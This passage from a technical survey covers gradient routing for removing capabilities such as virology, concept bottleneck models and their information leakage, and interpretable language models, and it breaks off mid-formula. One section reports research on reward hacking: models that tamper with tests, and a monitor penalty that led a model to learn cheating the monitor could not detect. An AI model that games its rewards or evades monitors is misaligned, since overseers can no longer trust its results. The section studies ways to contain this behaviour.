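where $E_1$ is the core, the other $E_i$ are the auxiliary modules, and $m_i$ is 1 if a module is on and 0 if it is off. There is no learned router. During training, the label of each batch determines which modules run, and after training the provider chooses them for each user. With four auxiliary modules, one model offers $2^4 = 16$ combinations.

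A batch from a specialized domain runs through the core and its own module, and always updates the module. A batch of general text always runs through the core and updates it, along with the attention layers and other shared weights. Three settings adjust this scheme:

| Setting | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Auxiliary factor | How often training draws batches from a specialized domain |
| Auxiliary spread | The probability that a specialized batch also updates the core and other shared weights |
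| Core robustness | The probability that a general batch also runs through, and updates, a randomly chosen auxiliary module |

To compare results across domains and model sizes, Roland and colleagues convert losses into compute. They train an ordinary model on all the data and fit a curve $L(s)$ to its loss on a given domain after $s$ training steps. Reading the curve backward gives $L^{-1}(\ell)$, the number of steps that the ordinary model needed to reach a loss of $\ell$. The compute ratio of another model $M$ is then

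$$\mathrm{CR}(M) = \frac{L^{-1}(\ell_M)}{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{ordinary}})}$$

Suppose the curve is $L(s) = 8s^{-0.1}$ and the ordinary model finishes at step 10,000 with a loss of 3.185. If a GRAM model has a loss of 3.346 with a module switched off, the ordinary model reached that loss after 6,100 steps, so the compute ratio is 0.61. Here, a 5 percent higher loss corresponds to 39 percent less compute.

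In a 26-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, Roland and colleagues measured a ratio of 0.61 on stories about a deadline when the module for those stories was off. A filtered model, which had never trained on deadline stories, scored 0.65. Most of what it takes to predict such a story can evidently be learned from other stories, so removal can realistically lower the ratio only to about the filtered model's level, not to zero.

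The effect is visible in how the model continued a prompt about a boy who wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound outside his home. With the module for alien encounters on, the model wrote about a small, glowing alien in the yard, but with the module off, it wrote that the boy saw tiny robots working in the fields.

The settings also involve trade-offs in the story model. Raising the auxiliary spread from 0 to 1 improved the ratio for topics whose module was on from 0.88 to 1.04, but it also raised the ratio for topics whose module was off from 0.69 to 0.89. Core robustness worked best at moderate values. At 0, general stories had a ratio of 0.98 with all modules off but only 0.87 with one on, because the modules had never trained on general text. At 1, switching all the modules off lowered the ratio to 0.79, because the core had come to depend on them.

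Averaged over the choices of which topic to keep, the story model gave these compute ratios:

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after fine-tuning on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Unlearning after training | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The unlearning method trains a finished model to make its predictions on unwanted text as uncertain as possible. A little fine-tuning brought the model's ratio back to almost 1. GRAM and the filtered models recovered much less, both by about the same amount.

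### Four specialized domains

The main test used models with 800 million parameters and four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a specialized codebase. The general data was 16 billion tokens of educational web text, code in other languages and scientific papers, while each specialized domain had only 40 million tokens. The general papers had the same format as the specialized ones, so a module could not appear useful just by learning that format. Each auxiliary module was a tenth as wide as the core.

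GRAM roughly matched models trained separately on filtered data, both on general text and on the domains it kept or removed. It produced five versions from one training run, whereas filtering needed five runs. The compute ratio for virology was about 0.98 with the virology module on. Gradually scaling the module's output from zero to full strength improved performance in its domain by degrees without affecting performance on general text, so a provider could also grant partial access.

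To test recovery, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens from a removed domain, for up to 200 passes, and kept the best result. GRAM limited recovery about as well as filtering did, while the unlearned model regained most of what it had lost. The test used much less data than the 92 million tokens in the Wikipedia experiment, and they expect an attacker with more data or compute to restore part of the capability, even in a filtered model.

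A simpler method did just as well in this comparison. It trains a model on general text only, freezes it, and then trains a low-rank adapter, a compact set of added weights, for each domain. So when the labels are complete, training on all the data together with routed gradients has no clear advantage over training the parts one after another. However, the adapters interfered with each other when several were on at once, while GRAM's modules could be combined without loss of performance, even though they had never all been on together during training.

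GRAM also worked better than the other methods when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues hid the labels of half the data when training models with 400 million parameters. GRAM ran the unlabeled batches through the whole model and updated all of it, while the other methods treated them as general text. With all specialized modules off, GRAM's compute ratio on the removed domains was 0.60, against 0.85 for both filtering and the adapters. Its ratio on general text was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99 for filtering. The researchers attribute the result to absorption but did not test this directly. They also had to make the auxiliary modules much smaller for GRAM to work in this setting.

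### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues tested whether the separation holds in larger models by training models of seven sizes between 50 million and 5 billion parameters, increasing the data in proportion. At each size, they compared GRAM with only the virology module on, the equivalent adapter model, and a model trained only on general text and virology.

The compute ratio for the removed domains fell as the filtered models grew, and fine-tuning recovered less. GRAM and the adapters followed the same trend. Roland and colleagues suspect that small models mostly learn general features of language from specialized text, features they can also learn from other text, while larger models learn more of the specialized content itself and so lose more when it is missing. The resistance to fine-tuning also increased partly because the recovery budget stayed fixed while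 the training data grew.

At 5 billion parameters, GRAM did unexpectedly well on virology, but this was probably an artifact. Each update combines gradients from several small batches. In the smaller GRAM models, gradients from general text diluted those meant for the auxiliary modules, and the researchers compensated by drawing specialized batches more often. For the 5-billion-parameter model, they fixed the dilution but kept the extra batches. In a test at 200 million parameters, the fix raised the ratio for virology from 0.75 to 1.11. The researchers did only one run each at 2 and 5 billion parameters, and none of the models went through the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

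### Routing cheating into a disposable adapter

The label on an example can also describe a behavior. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and becomes more likely to repeat behavior that earns a high reward. If the reward is flawed, the model may learn to earn it in ways the developers did not intend, which is called reward hacking. Developers can use a monitor to flag suspected cheating and reduce the reward for it, but as the first section noted, this can lead the model to misbehave in ways that are harder to detect.

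Cloud and colleagues studied a toy version of this problem, in which a small network moved around a grid and was meant to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. The reward could distinguish the two only on certain labeled squares. Ordinary training produced a network that avoided ghosts on those squares and approached them elsewhere. With gradient routing, the labeled attempts trained one module to reach diamonds and another to reach ghosts, and the researchers then ran the network with only the diamond module. With labels on 5 percent of the squares, this network did about as well as other methods did with six times as many labels.

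Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied the idea to language models. Their method, GRAFT, freezes a trained model and adds two adapters of equal size to every MLP block, a retain adapter and a forget adapter. Each training step works as follows:

1. With both adapters on, the model makes several attempts at each task. The flawed reward scores them, and the monitor flags some as cheating without changing their scores.
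2. Unflagged attempts update both adapters. Flagged attempts update only the forget adapter, at double strength.
3. With only the retain adapter on, the model attempts tasks from a separate anchor environment, ideally one where cheating is impossible. These attempts update the retain adapter.

After training, the developers delete the forget adapter. If $B_U$, $B_F$ and $B_A$ are the unflagged, flagged and anchor attempts, $N$ is their total number and $\ell$ is the loss summed over a set of attempts, the gradients for the two adapters are

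$$g_{\text{retain}} = \frac{1}{N}\nabla_{\theta_{\text{retain}}}\big[\ell(B_U) + 0\cdot\ell(B_F) + \ell(B_A)\big], \qquad g_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{N}\nabla_{\theta_{\text{forget}}}\big[\ell(B_U) + 2\,\ell(B_F)\big]$$

The factor of 2 compensates for the adapter that doesn't learn. Without this factor, the model would learn flagged behavior more slowly than unflagged behavior, and the monitor would indirectly act as a penalty.

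The standard algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same task, but GRAFT leaves flagged attempts out of that average. Suppose that four attempts consist of an honest success with a reward of 1, a flagged one with a reward of 1, and two failures with a reward of 0. The standard average is 0.5, so the three unflagged attempts score 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. These scores add up to −0.5, which means the retain adapter would mostly learn what to avoid. Without the flagged attempt, the average is 1/3, and the scores are 2/3, −1/3 and −1/3, which add up to zero.

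In the main experiment, a model with 8 billion parameters solved arithmetic puzzles by writing code. The reward depended on a test that the model could tamper with, and the monitor detected only one of several ways to tamper with it. The anchor environment consisted of ordinary programming problems.

| Training | Attempts that cheated |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 4.7% |
| Reward penalty for flagged attempts | About 26% |
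| GRAFT without routing | About 22% |
| GRAFT | 1.6% |

The penalty eliminated the kind of cheating that the monitor recognized, but the model learned another kind. A developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no cheating. In the version without routing, all attempts updated both adapters and the researchers still deleted one of them, so the difference of about 20 percentage points is due to the routing. The GRAFT model cheated on up to 38 percent of attempts before the researchers deleted its forget adapter. Afterward, the share of puzzles it solved honestly was roughly 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's and about the same as that of the version without routing.

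GRAFT's advantage depends partly on the task. When cheating was possible on only half of the puzzles, GRAFT did no better than inoculation prompting, a method that includes an instruction to cheat in the training prompts and removes it after training.

Anchor environments are meant to keep the model working once the forget adapter is gone. Nothing else in the training directly optimizes what the model does with the retain adapter alone. Anchors made little difference in the puzzle experiment, where the model solved 79.2 percent of puzzles with them and 77.8 percent without. But Ward and colleagues also trained a model with 135 million parameters in six toy environments. Without anchors, its performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two environments and below the starting model's in a third environment. Since it may be hard to find an environment free of opportunities to cheat,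 the toy experiments used the original environment and penalized flagged attempts only during the anchor steps.

Ward and colleagues then tried the method on a model with 32 billion parameters, this time training it to imitate recorded attempts at programming tasks. Half of the recordings contained cheating, and they labeled a fifth of those. The retain adapter therefore still learned from data in which about 44 percent of the recordings were unlabeled cheating. The resulting model never cheated on 99 new tasks that came with an instruction to cheat. The original model and one trained only on honest recordings each cheated about 30 percent of the time, and the version trained without routing cheated about 80 percent.

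That is a stronger effect than removing the bad data, but a developer may not want a model to refuse an explicit instruction. Without the instruction, the advantage was unclear. Models trained with most methods cheated on fewer than 5 percent of tasks, and the version without routing solved more tasks correctly than GRAFT. The researchers trained each model only once.

### Why undetected cheating also disappears

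Absorption is only one possible explanation for GRAFT's results. In reinforcement learning, a model that already earns its reward through a detectable trick has little to gain from discovering others, so the retain adapter may never be trained on them. This can't explain the 32-billion-parameter experiment, which used recordings fixed in advance. There, the forget adapter may have made all kinds of cheating more predictable, which reduces the error on unlabeled cases and leaves less for the retain adapter to learn. Ward and colleagues distinguish this from absorption proper, in which the forget adapter also takes a larger share of each update. They found little direct evidence of absorption proper, because gradient sizes in their toy environments did not separate the two adapters as clearly as in the Spanish experiment.

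All of this depends on how far the forget adapter generalizes. After training on the puzzles, the 8-billion-parameter model with both adapters cheated on 39.6 percent of problems in a different programming environment, mostly in a way that had been impossible in the puzzles. Removing the forget adapter lowered this to 9.9 percent, close to the starting model's 11.5 percent, so the adapter had learned something broader than the trick the monitor flagged. But removing it made almost no difference in four of five further variants, which looked less like the training environment. In one toy environment, when the kinds of cheating that the monitor could and could not detect were swapped, the model still cheated about 60 percent of the time after the forget adapter was removed.

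The form of the adapters also matters. If two adapters simply add $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ to the same weight matrix $W$, the network uses only the sum $W + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2$, and therefore

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta_1} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta_2}$$

Every unflagged attempt then changes both in the same way, so they become similar. Ward and colleagues found that low-rank adapters, which come close to this case, separated behaviors less well. The adapters in GRAFT have their own units, which can specialize. In GRAM, by contrast, replacing the auxiliary modules with low-rank adapters made little difference.

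GRAFT can lose useful skills, because they can end up in the forget adapter and disappear with it. It often did worse on the intended task than a reward penalty did. It can also fail if the model cheats on every attempt, because then there is no honest success to reinforce.

### A label names a topic, not an algorithm

A label such as "virology" or "flagged" determines which part of the network an example updates, but it doesn't describe the steps of any computation. Suppose the designer of the digit network from the first section routes all images with a 7 on the left to one group of units. The group may learn to recognize a 7, or it may learn typical strokes that later layers use to recognize the digit. Nothing requires it to output the digit in a form that someone could read or replace. Gradient routing can therefore support removal and access control, but it doesn't provide an intermediate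 value to correct or an interface at which to test the parts separately.

Roland and colleagues looked at which words depend on a module. In a sentence about a dormant herpes virus, switching off the virology module raised the loss on words such as "latency" and "viral" and left grammatical words almost unchanged. This shows that the module affects the right subject, but not whether it stores facts about viruses, common phrases from virology papers, or both.

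Labels also don't remove the entanglement described in the first section, such as the overlap between knowledge of biological weapons and ordinary biology. Cloud and colleagues hope that routing can isolate a narrower part of that knowledge than filtering can, but they accept that removing one capability may necessarily damage another that depends on the same knowledge. The Wikipedia experiment shows this on a small scale, since dropping only the biology articles made the model worse at medicine, chemistry and earth science. The auxiliary spread in GRAM involves the same tradeoff during training, because letting specialized text improve the shared weights also leaves more of the specialty in the model when its module is off.

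The experiments so far divide data into categories that are easy to label: languages, Wikipedia subjects, or Lisp and other code. Apart from the tests of cheating, they mainly measure how well a model predicts text. That measure doesn't show whether a model without its virology module could still help someone with a dangerous procedure, especially if that person supplies the missing facts in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be as vulnerable as filtering to facts supplied this way.

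## Concept bottlenecks and the information that leaks through them

A concept bottleneck is a layer in which each unit represents a named concept, such as "has a red wing", and the network has to predict its answer from those units alone. Unlike gradient routing, it provides intermediate values that a person can read and correct. However, a unit can predict its concept correctly and still carry other information that the rest of the network uses.

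### Predicting the concepts first

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older idea for modern networks. They split a network into two parts. The concept predictor $g$ turns an input $x$ into one number per concept, $\hat{c} = g(x)$, and the label predictor $f$ turns those numbers into the answer, $\hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$. Each training example needs the correct label $y$ and the correct value $c_j$ of every concept. For yes-or-no concepts, the two losses are

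$$L_C = -\sum_j \big[c_j \ln \hat{c}_j + (1 - c_j)\ln(1 - \hat{c}_j)\big], \qquad L_Y = -\ln p_f(y \mid \hat{c})$$

where $p_f(y \mid \hat{c})$ is the probability that the label predictor gives to the correct label.

There are three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, $g$ learns from $L_C$, and $f$ learns separately from the true concept values. Sequential training trains $g$ first in the same way, then trains $f$ on the concept values that $g$ predicts. Joint training minimizes $L_Y + \lambda L_C$ for both parts at once, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the concept loss.

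Koh and colleagues tested all three on two tasks. In one, the model uses ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, to predict the severity of arthritis in a knee X-ray on a scale from 0 to 3. In the other, it uses 112 attributes to predict which of 200 bird species a photograph shows.

| Training | Knee X-rays, typical error in grade | Birds, wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
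| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| No concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

In these early results, the bottleneck did not increase error on X-rays, but increased it by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points on birds. When the researchers pasted the birds onto backgrounds that no longer matched the ones in training, the bottleneck models got 48 to 50 percent of species wrong, compared with 63 percent for the network without concepts.

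### Correcting a concept

Suppose that the label predictor for a knee computes

$$\text{grade} = 0.2 + 1.0 \times \text{narrowing} + 0.8 \times \text{spur}$$

with both concepts between 0 and 1. For one X-ray, the concept predictor gives 0.1 for narrowing and 0.9 for a spur, so the grade is 1.02. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and sets its value to 0. The label predictor runs again and returns 0.3.

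Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by inserting the true values from the dataset. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. After all ten corrections, independent training gave the best results, because its label predictor had learned from true values. But in a joint model with a very small $\lambda$, corrections slightly increased the error.

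The bird results are probably too favorable, because Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concept labels, decided by majority vote, and assumed that the person making the corrections is never wrong.

### How 0.83 can name a species

Suppose that two species both have red wings. The true value of "has a red wing" is 1 for both, so it can't distinguish them. Now suppose that the concept predictor gives 0.83 for every bird of the first species and 0.97 for every bird of the second. If values above 0.5 count as "yes", these predictions are all correct, but the label predictor can still learn to tell the species apart from the two values.

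Joint training rewards this arrangement. Giving 0.83 instead of 0.97 raises the concept loss by

$$-\ln 0.83 + \ln 0.97 \approx 0.16$$

for each bird of the first species. Koh and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.01$ for birds, which reduces this cost to 0.0016. Telling the two species apart can lower the label loss by as much as $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

The arrangement also means that a valid correction can make the answer wrong. If a birdwatcher confirms that a bird of the first species has a red wing by changing the value from 0.83 to 1, the value moves closer to the code for the second species, and the model gives the wrong answer.

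Information can leak even when the concept predictor never learns from the label. A predicted probability depends on how clearly an image shows the concept. If one species has duller wings, its predicted probabilities for "red wings" will tend to be lower, and a label predictor trained afterwards can use the difference to identify the species.

### Concepts that should be useless

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this leakage with handwritten digits. The task was to say whether a digit is odd or even, and the only two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers removed all 4s and 5s from the data, so both concepts were always false and the label predictor should have been right half the time. With sequential training, it was right 69 percent of the time. The concept predictor's outputs still varied with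 the shape of the digit, and the label predictor had learned to use that variation.

They then replaced the concepts with random ones. Each was defined by a random plane through the space of possible images and was true for images on one side of it. A network that predicted odd or even from the concept probabilities was 59 percent accurate with one random concept and 92 percent accurate with 100. Using the true 0/1 values of the same 100 concepts gave 78 percent accuracy. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the concepts are relevant to the task.

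A missing concept makes leakage worse. In another of their tests, the label depended on whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the network had concept units for only two of them. Those two concepts determine the label when they agree, which is half of the time. When they disagree, the network can only guess, so the two concepts alone allow 75 percent accuracy. The jointly trained network scored over 90 percent, and its two units partly predicted the third number. Adding a free unit for the missing concept didn't solve the problem, because the unit did not reliably learn that concept.

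Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found the same pattern in the knee X-rays. They trained networks with a single concept each and compared them with a predictor that received the true value of that concept. For one concept, the predictor with the true value had a typical error of 0.80, while the joint network's error was 0.44. Using all ten concepts only lowered the joint network's error to 0.42.

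Margeloiu and colleagues also mapped which parts of a bird photograph most affected each concept unit. The unit for wing pattern responded to the whole bird, and the one for leg color did not focus on the legs, even with independent training. Perhaps the network infers leg color from the rest of the bird, since all birds of a species have the same labels. They caution that the mapping methods may not suit these networks.

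### Measuring the leak

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, proposed a score for how much a unit reveals about the label beyond what its true concept reveals:

$$\mathrm{CTL}_j = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}_j; y) - I(c_j; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, $H(y)$ is the entropy of the label, and CTL stands for concepts-task leakage. In the red-wing example, the true concept gives no information about the species, while the predicted value determines it completely, so the score is 1. A second score measures the information the units carry about one another.

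Networks that predict concepts and labels equally well can differ greatly in leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two networks on pictures of simple 3D shapes, one with $\lambda = 0.1$ and one with $\lambda = 0.01$. Both predicted every concept and every label correctly. When the researchers replaced all the predicted concepts with their true values, the first network's label accuracy stayed at 100 percent and the second's fell to about 33 percent.

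Raising $\lambda$ reduced leakage but did not eliminate it. Leakage was also higher when the concept list was incomplete, when the label predictor was too simple to compute the label from the true concepts, and when the units passed on raw scores, which have no upper or lower limit, instead of probabilities. Koh and colleagues had seen a related tradeoff in bird classification, where switching a joint model from raw scores to probabilities increased its error rate from 19.9 to 22.4 percent but made corrections more effective.

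A low leakage score doesn't prove that a network uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a score of 0.05 for a standard bottleneck and almost zero for an energy-based model, which searches for the labels and concepts that best fit an image. The energy-based model's concept units leak nothing because it predicts the label directly from the image.

### Rounding to 0 or 1

The most direct remedy is a hard bottleneck, which rounds each concept to 0 or 1 before the label predictor receives it, so 0.83 and 0.97 both become 1. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this with concepts chosen to be unrelated to the label. Accuracy was high when the label predictor received probabilities, but fell to about 50 percent, the level of guessing, when it received rounded values.

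Rounding removes useful information along with the leak. When the probability of a hooked beak is 0.55, the label predictor can rely more on other features, but rounding it to 1 hides that uncertainty. Rounding also doesn't block all unintended information. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) points out that irrelevant hard concepts can still pass some on, as the 100 random ones did. Parisini and colleagues wouldn't count that case as leakage, because the true labels of the random concepts contain the same information. But a designer still has much the same problem, because the network gets its answers from concepts that have no meaning.

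### Predicting concepts together

A standard bottleneck predicts each concept separately, so correcting one leaves the others unchanged. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez proposed an alternative in 2022, which *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes. Their autoregressive predictor works through hard concepts in a fixed order, and each prediction takes the earlier ones into account:

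$$p(c \mid x) = \prod_j p(c_j \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{j-1})$$

This recovers some of the accuracy that rounding loses, because the network can learn which concepts occur together. But the network has to predict the concepts one at a time, and correcting a late concept updates the earlier ones only through slow, approximate sampling.

Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoids the fixed order. Park's network assumes that each image belongs to one of several hidden profiles, which are typical combinations of concepts. Suppose that two profiles are equally likely for a photograph. In the first, a black crown and a black throat each have a probability of 0.9, and in the second, each has a probability of 0.1. The throat is then black with a probability of 0.5. If a person confirms the black crown, the first profile's probability rises to 0.9, and the probability of a black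 throat becomes

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

Park's method identified the species in 72.4 percent of the bird photographs, compared with 69.2 percent for the autoregressive predictor and 67.3 percent for a plain hard bottleneck.

Neither method adds concepts to the list. If the list lacks something the task requires, a hard bottleneck cannot pass it on. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a network that recommends cancer treatment from concepts describing a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of those concepts covers.

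### A vector for each concept

Concept embedding models, which Espinosa Zarlenga and others introduced in 2022, give each concept much more room. For concept $j$, the network computes two lists of numbers from the image, $\hat{c}_j^{+}$ for "present" and $\hat{c}_j^{-}$ for "absent", along with a probability $\hat{p}_j$. The label predictor receives the mixture

$$\hat{p}_j\,\hat{c}_j^{+} + (1 - \hat{p}_j)\,\hat{c}_j^{-}$$

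A person corrects the concept by setting $\hat{p}_j$ to 1 or 0, which selects one of the lists. Training applies such corrections at random so that the network learns to respond to them.

These models are more accurate than standard bottlenecks, but the concept loss applies only to $\hat{p}_j$, so the lists can carry anything that helps predict the label. Parisini and colleagues cite a test on birds in which removing up to 90 percent of the concepts left accuracy essentially unchanged. In their own experiments, stronger concept supervision made each list carry more information about the other concepts, the opposite of what they found in standard bottlenecks.

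They also found that correcting a concept can improve the answer even if the network makes little use of that concept. In two of five datasets, the list that matched the concept's true state carried more information about the label than the other list did, so selecting it improves the answer. Good results after corrections are therefore weaker evidence that the network uses its concepts in these models than in a standard bottleneck.

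### A side channel for what the list lacks

Another approach keeps the concept units simple and adds free units $z$ beside them, so the answer becomes $f(\hat{c}, z)$. Koh and colleagues had warned that such a side channel prevents clean corrections, because $z$ may also carry the concept a person is trying to change. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) also notes that it is hard to separate what the free units carry from the concepts. In their survey of interpretable designs, Gao and colleagues still count these networks as interpretable, but accept that the networks' explanations match the actual computation less closely.

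*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because real concept lists are rarely complete. An independently trained bottleneck with 22 of the 112 bird concepts identified 47.6 percent of species, while a network with the same 22 concepts and 500 free units identified 73.3 percent.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The free units must carry what the concepts lack, and the information about each concept must stay in the part that a correction changes. To encourage this, training adds the label loss that results when all concepts have their true values:

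$$L_{\text{int}} = -\ln p_f(y \mid c, z)$$

This extends independent training to networks with a side channel. When the concept list was incomplete and the side channel was large, corrections improved accuracy with this term but were almost useless without it. The network trained with the term also relied on much the same concepts as the strict bottleneck. On average, the two shared 4.3 of the five most heavily weighted units for a species, compared with 4.5 for two strict bottlenecks trained from different random starts.

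In another test, Espinosa Zarlenga chose 22 units in an ordinary network and trained the network with $L_{\text{int}}$ but without any concept loss. The units still came to follow their concepts to some extent. Averaged over the concepts, a unit gave a higher score to an image that showed its concept than to one that didn't about 81 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Inserting a value into a unit and training the rest of the network to respond correctly can therefore give the unit its meaning. Training on swapped internal states uses the same idea.

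Parisini and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from incomplete concept lists. They advise that a task is not suited to a concept-based approach if no further concept labels are available, and they consider concept embedding models a poor fit for high-risk uses. Much of the disagreement is about what the concepts are for. A network with a side channel may work well for a doctor who wants to correct one known mistake, but not for an auditor who wants to rule out other reasons for a diagnosis, because 500 unlabeled units can contain such reasons.

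### When one correction makes things worse

Even the first use can make a prediction worse, because people rarely check every concept. In the knee formula, a joint that is narrowed (1) but has no spur (0) should get a grade of 1.2. If the network instead predicts 0 for narrowing and 1 for a spur, the grade is 1.0. If the radiologist then corrects only the spur, the grade falls to 0.2, which is much further from the correct value.

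This can happen without any leakage. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) studied networks with a side channel, where errors in the concepts can also become entangled with the free units. They proved that coming close to meeting Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions doesn't prevent harm. However closely the conditions must be met, and however large an increase in average error one chooses, one can construct a case where correcting the concepts raises the error by at least that much.

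In their experiments, harm was greater when the concept list was less complete. Training with $L_{\text{int}}$ reduced the harm after all concepts had been corrected, but did not reliably protect the steps in between. Verghese and colleagues therefore added a penalty whenever correcting one more concept increases the label loss. If $R_S$ is the average loss after correcting the set of concepts $S$, the goal is

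$$R_{S \cup \{j\}} \le R_S$$

for every set $S$ and every further concept $j$. Combining both terms made harmful partial corrections much rarer and smaller, and accuracy stayed about the same.

### Concept labels from language models

Labeling 112 attributes by hand is expensive, so many recent methods have a language model write the list of concepts. A common version, the label-free bottleneck, then estimates how strongly each concept applies using CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image.

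Park tested whether such networks depend on what their concepts mean. The test shuffles the concept labels across the training images, so that they carry no information about the images, and trains the network again. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, a network that relies on its concepts should then be right about 1 percent of the time. Park's model and the hard bottleneck both scored 1 percent. The label-free model scored 65.3 percent, about the same as the 64.8 percent it reached with unshuffled labels. Correcting 50 of its concepts lowered its accuracy to 61.2 percent, while the hard bottleneck improved from 62.0 to 64.0 percent.

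The labels can also be wrong. Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, ask a language model for the features that identify each class, such as goldfish, and have an object detector look for those features in the photographs. They keep only detections above a confidence threshold, which they choose on separate data so that three average measures stay within set limits: how specific the concepts are to the right class, how well they cover it, and how varied they are. The guarantee covers only these averages, so individual labels can still be wrong. The detector also searches each training photograph only for the features of its known class, so the concept labels partly reflect the class that the network is supposed to predict from them.

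A language model can also replace the label predictor. In *Chat-CBM* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the language model receives the names of the detected concepts, a few examples and a short list of candidate classes, and picks one of the classes. A user can then mention a feature that isn't on the concept list, such as a forward-arching feather on a bird's head.

### The remaining gap in accuracy

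He and his colleagues compared several designs on the bird photographs and on AwA2, a set of animal photographs. The table gives the share of correct labels.

| Network | Birds | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | 82.5% | 95.3% |
| Hard bottleneck | 70.8% | 90.1% |
| Standard bottleneck | 75.2% | 92.3% |
| Concept embeddings | 79.9% | 92.4% |
| Standard bottleneck with a language model as label predictor | 81.5% | 96.4% |

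The strictest design is almost 12 percentage points less accurate on birds and 5 points less accurate on animals. Using the language model nearly closes the gap on birds and more than closes it on animals, but the model adds its own knowledge of animals, and an ordinary predictor uses the concept scores to select its candidate classes. How much accuracy is lost by rounding also depends on the training setup. In Park's experiments on birds, the hard bottleneck was only 0.3 points less accurate than the one that used probabilities.

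The bird photographs are also an unusually favorable case, because each species has its own fixed set of concept values and the full list is enough to identify any bird's species. The concepts a doctor or engineer could write down are seldom enough to determine the answer.

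## Concept bottlenecks in large language models

A language model picks each token from a vocabulary of around 100,000, and the text can be about anything, so no list of named concepts could determine its choices. Concept bottlenecks for language models therefore need a side channel for everything the list leaves out. In CB-LLM, a 2025 design by Sun and others, this channel runs beside the concept units. According to a survey by Gao and colleagues, concept information is removed from the channel by adversarial training, in which one part of the system learns to recover the concepts from the channel while the channel learns to prevent this.

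CB-LLM used short concept lists for particular tasks. Its list for news articles included world, sport, business and technology. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) consider such lists far too narrow for training a general model. They describe Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls it the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design.

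### A library of 33,732 concepts

Nobody could write and apply enough concept labels by hand, so Guide Labs automated the work in three stages:

1. The researchers split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, most of them a paragraph or two long. A language model, Mistral Small 3.1, wrote about 10 to 15 tags for each chunk, which produced 14 million different tags.
2. They sorted the tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning and discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones. Mistral named the remaining clusters, and the researchers merged near-duplicates.
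3. They trained a smaller model to assign the resulting concepts to new text, and ran it on 11 billion chunks containing more than a trillion tokens.

Nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are topics, such as academic publishing. About 38 percent fall under science and 8 percent under medicine. About 126 others cover tone, references to demographic groups, and matters relevant to alignment.

The concept labels fit the text only loosely. Mistral also rated their fit to held-out chunks on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 2.94. Madsen and colleagues counted a 2 as a success, although the instructions defined it as a weak or tangential connection. On small samples from the earlier stages, people's ratings were about 0.4 points higher than Mistral's.

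A separate study tested whether the concept names make sense to people. For each of 100 concepts, the researchers listed the words that appear unusually often in chunks with that label. Nine people tried to name the concept from the words alone. They judged that the words formed a recognizable concept in 55 percent of responses and that they were incoherent in 17 percent. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the lists without knowing where the names came from. Mistral's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by people averaged 3.50, and names borrowed from similar concepts averaged 2.72 or less. The names describe the labeled text reasonably well, but the study did not examine the units of the trained model.

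### Three paths to the output layer

Steerling-8B is a transformer with 32 layers. Unlike most language models, it fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64 and can do so in any order within a block. After the last layer, each token has a hidden state $h$ of 4,096 numbers. In an ordinary model, $h$ goes straight to the output layer, which computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. In Steerling-8B, a concept module first divides it into three parts:

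$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat{k} = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat{u} = \sum_j u_j U_j$$

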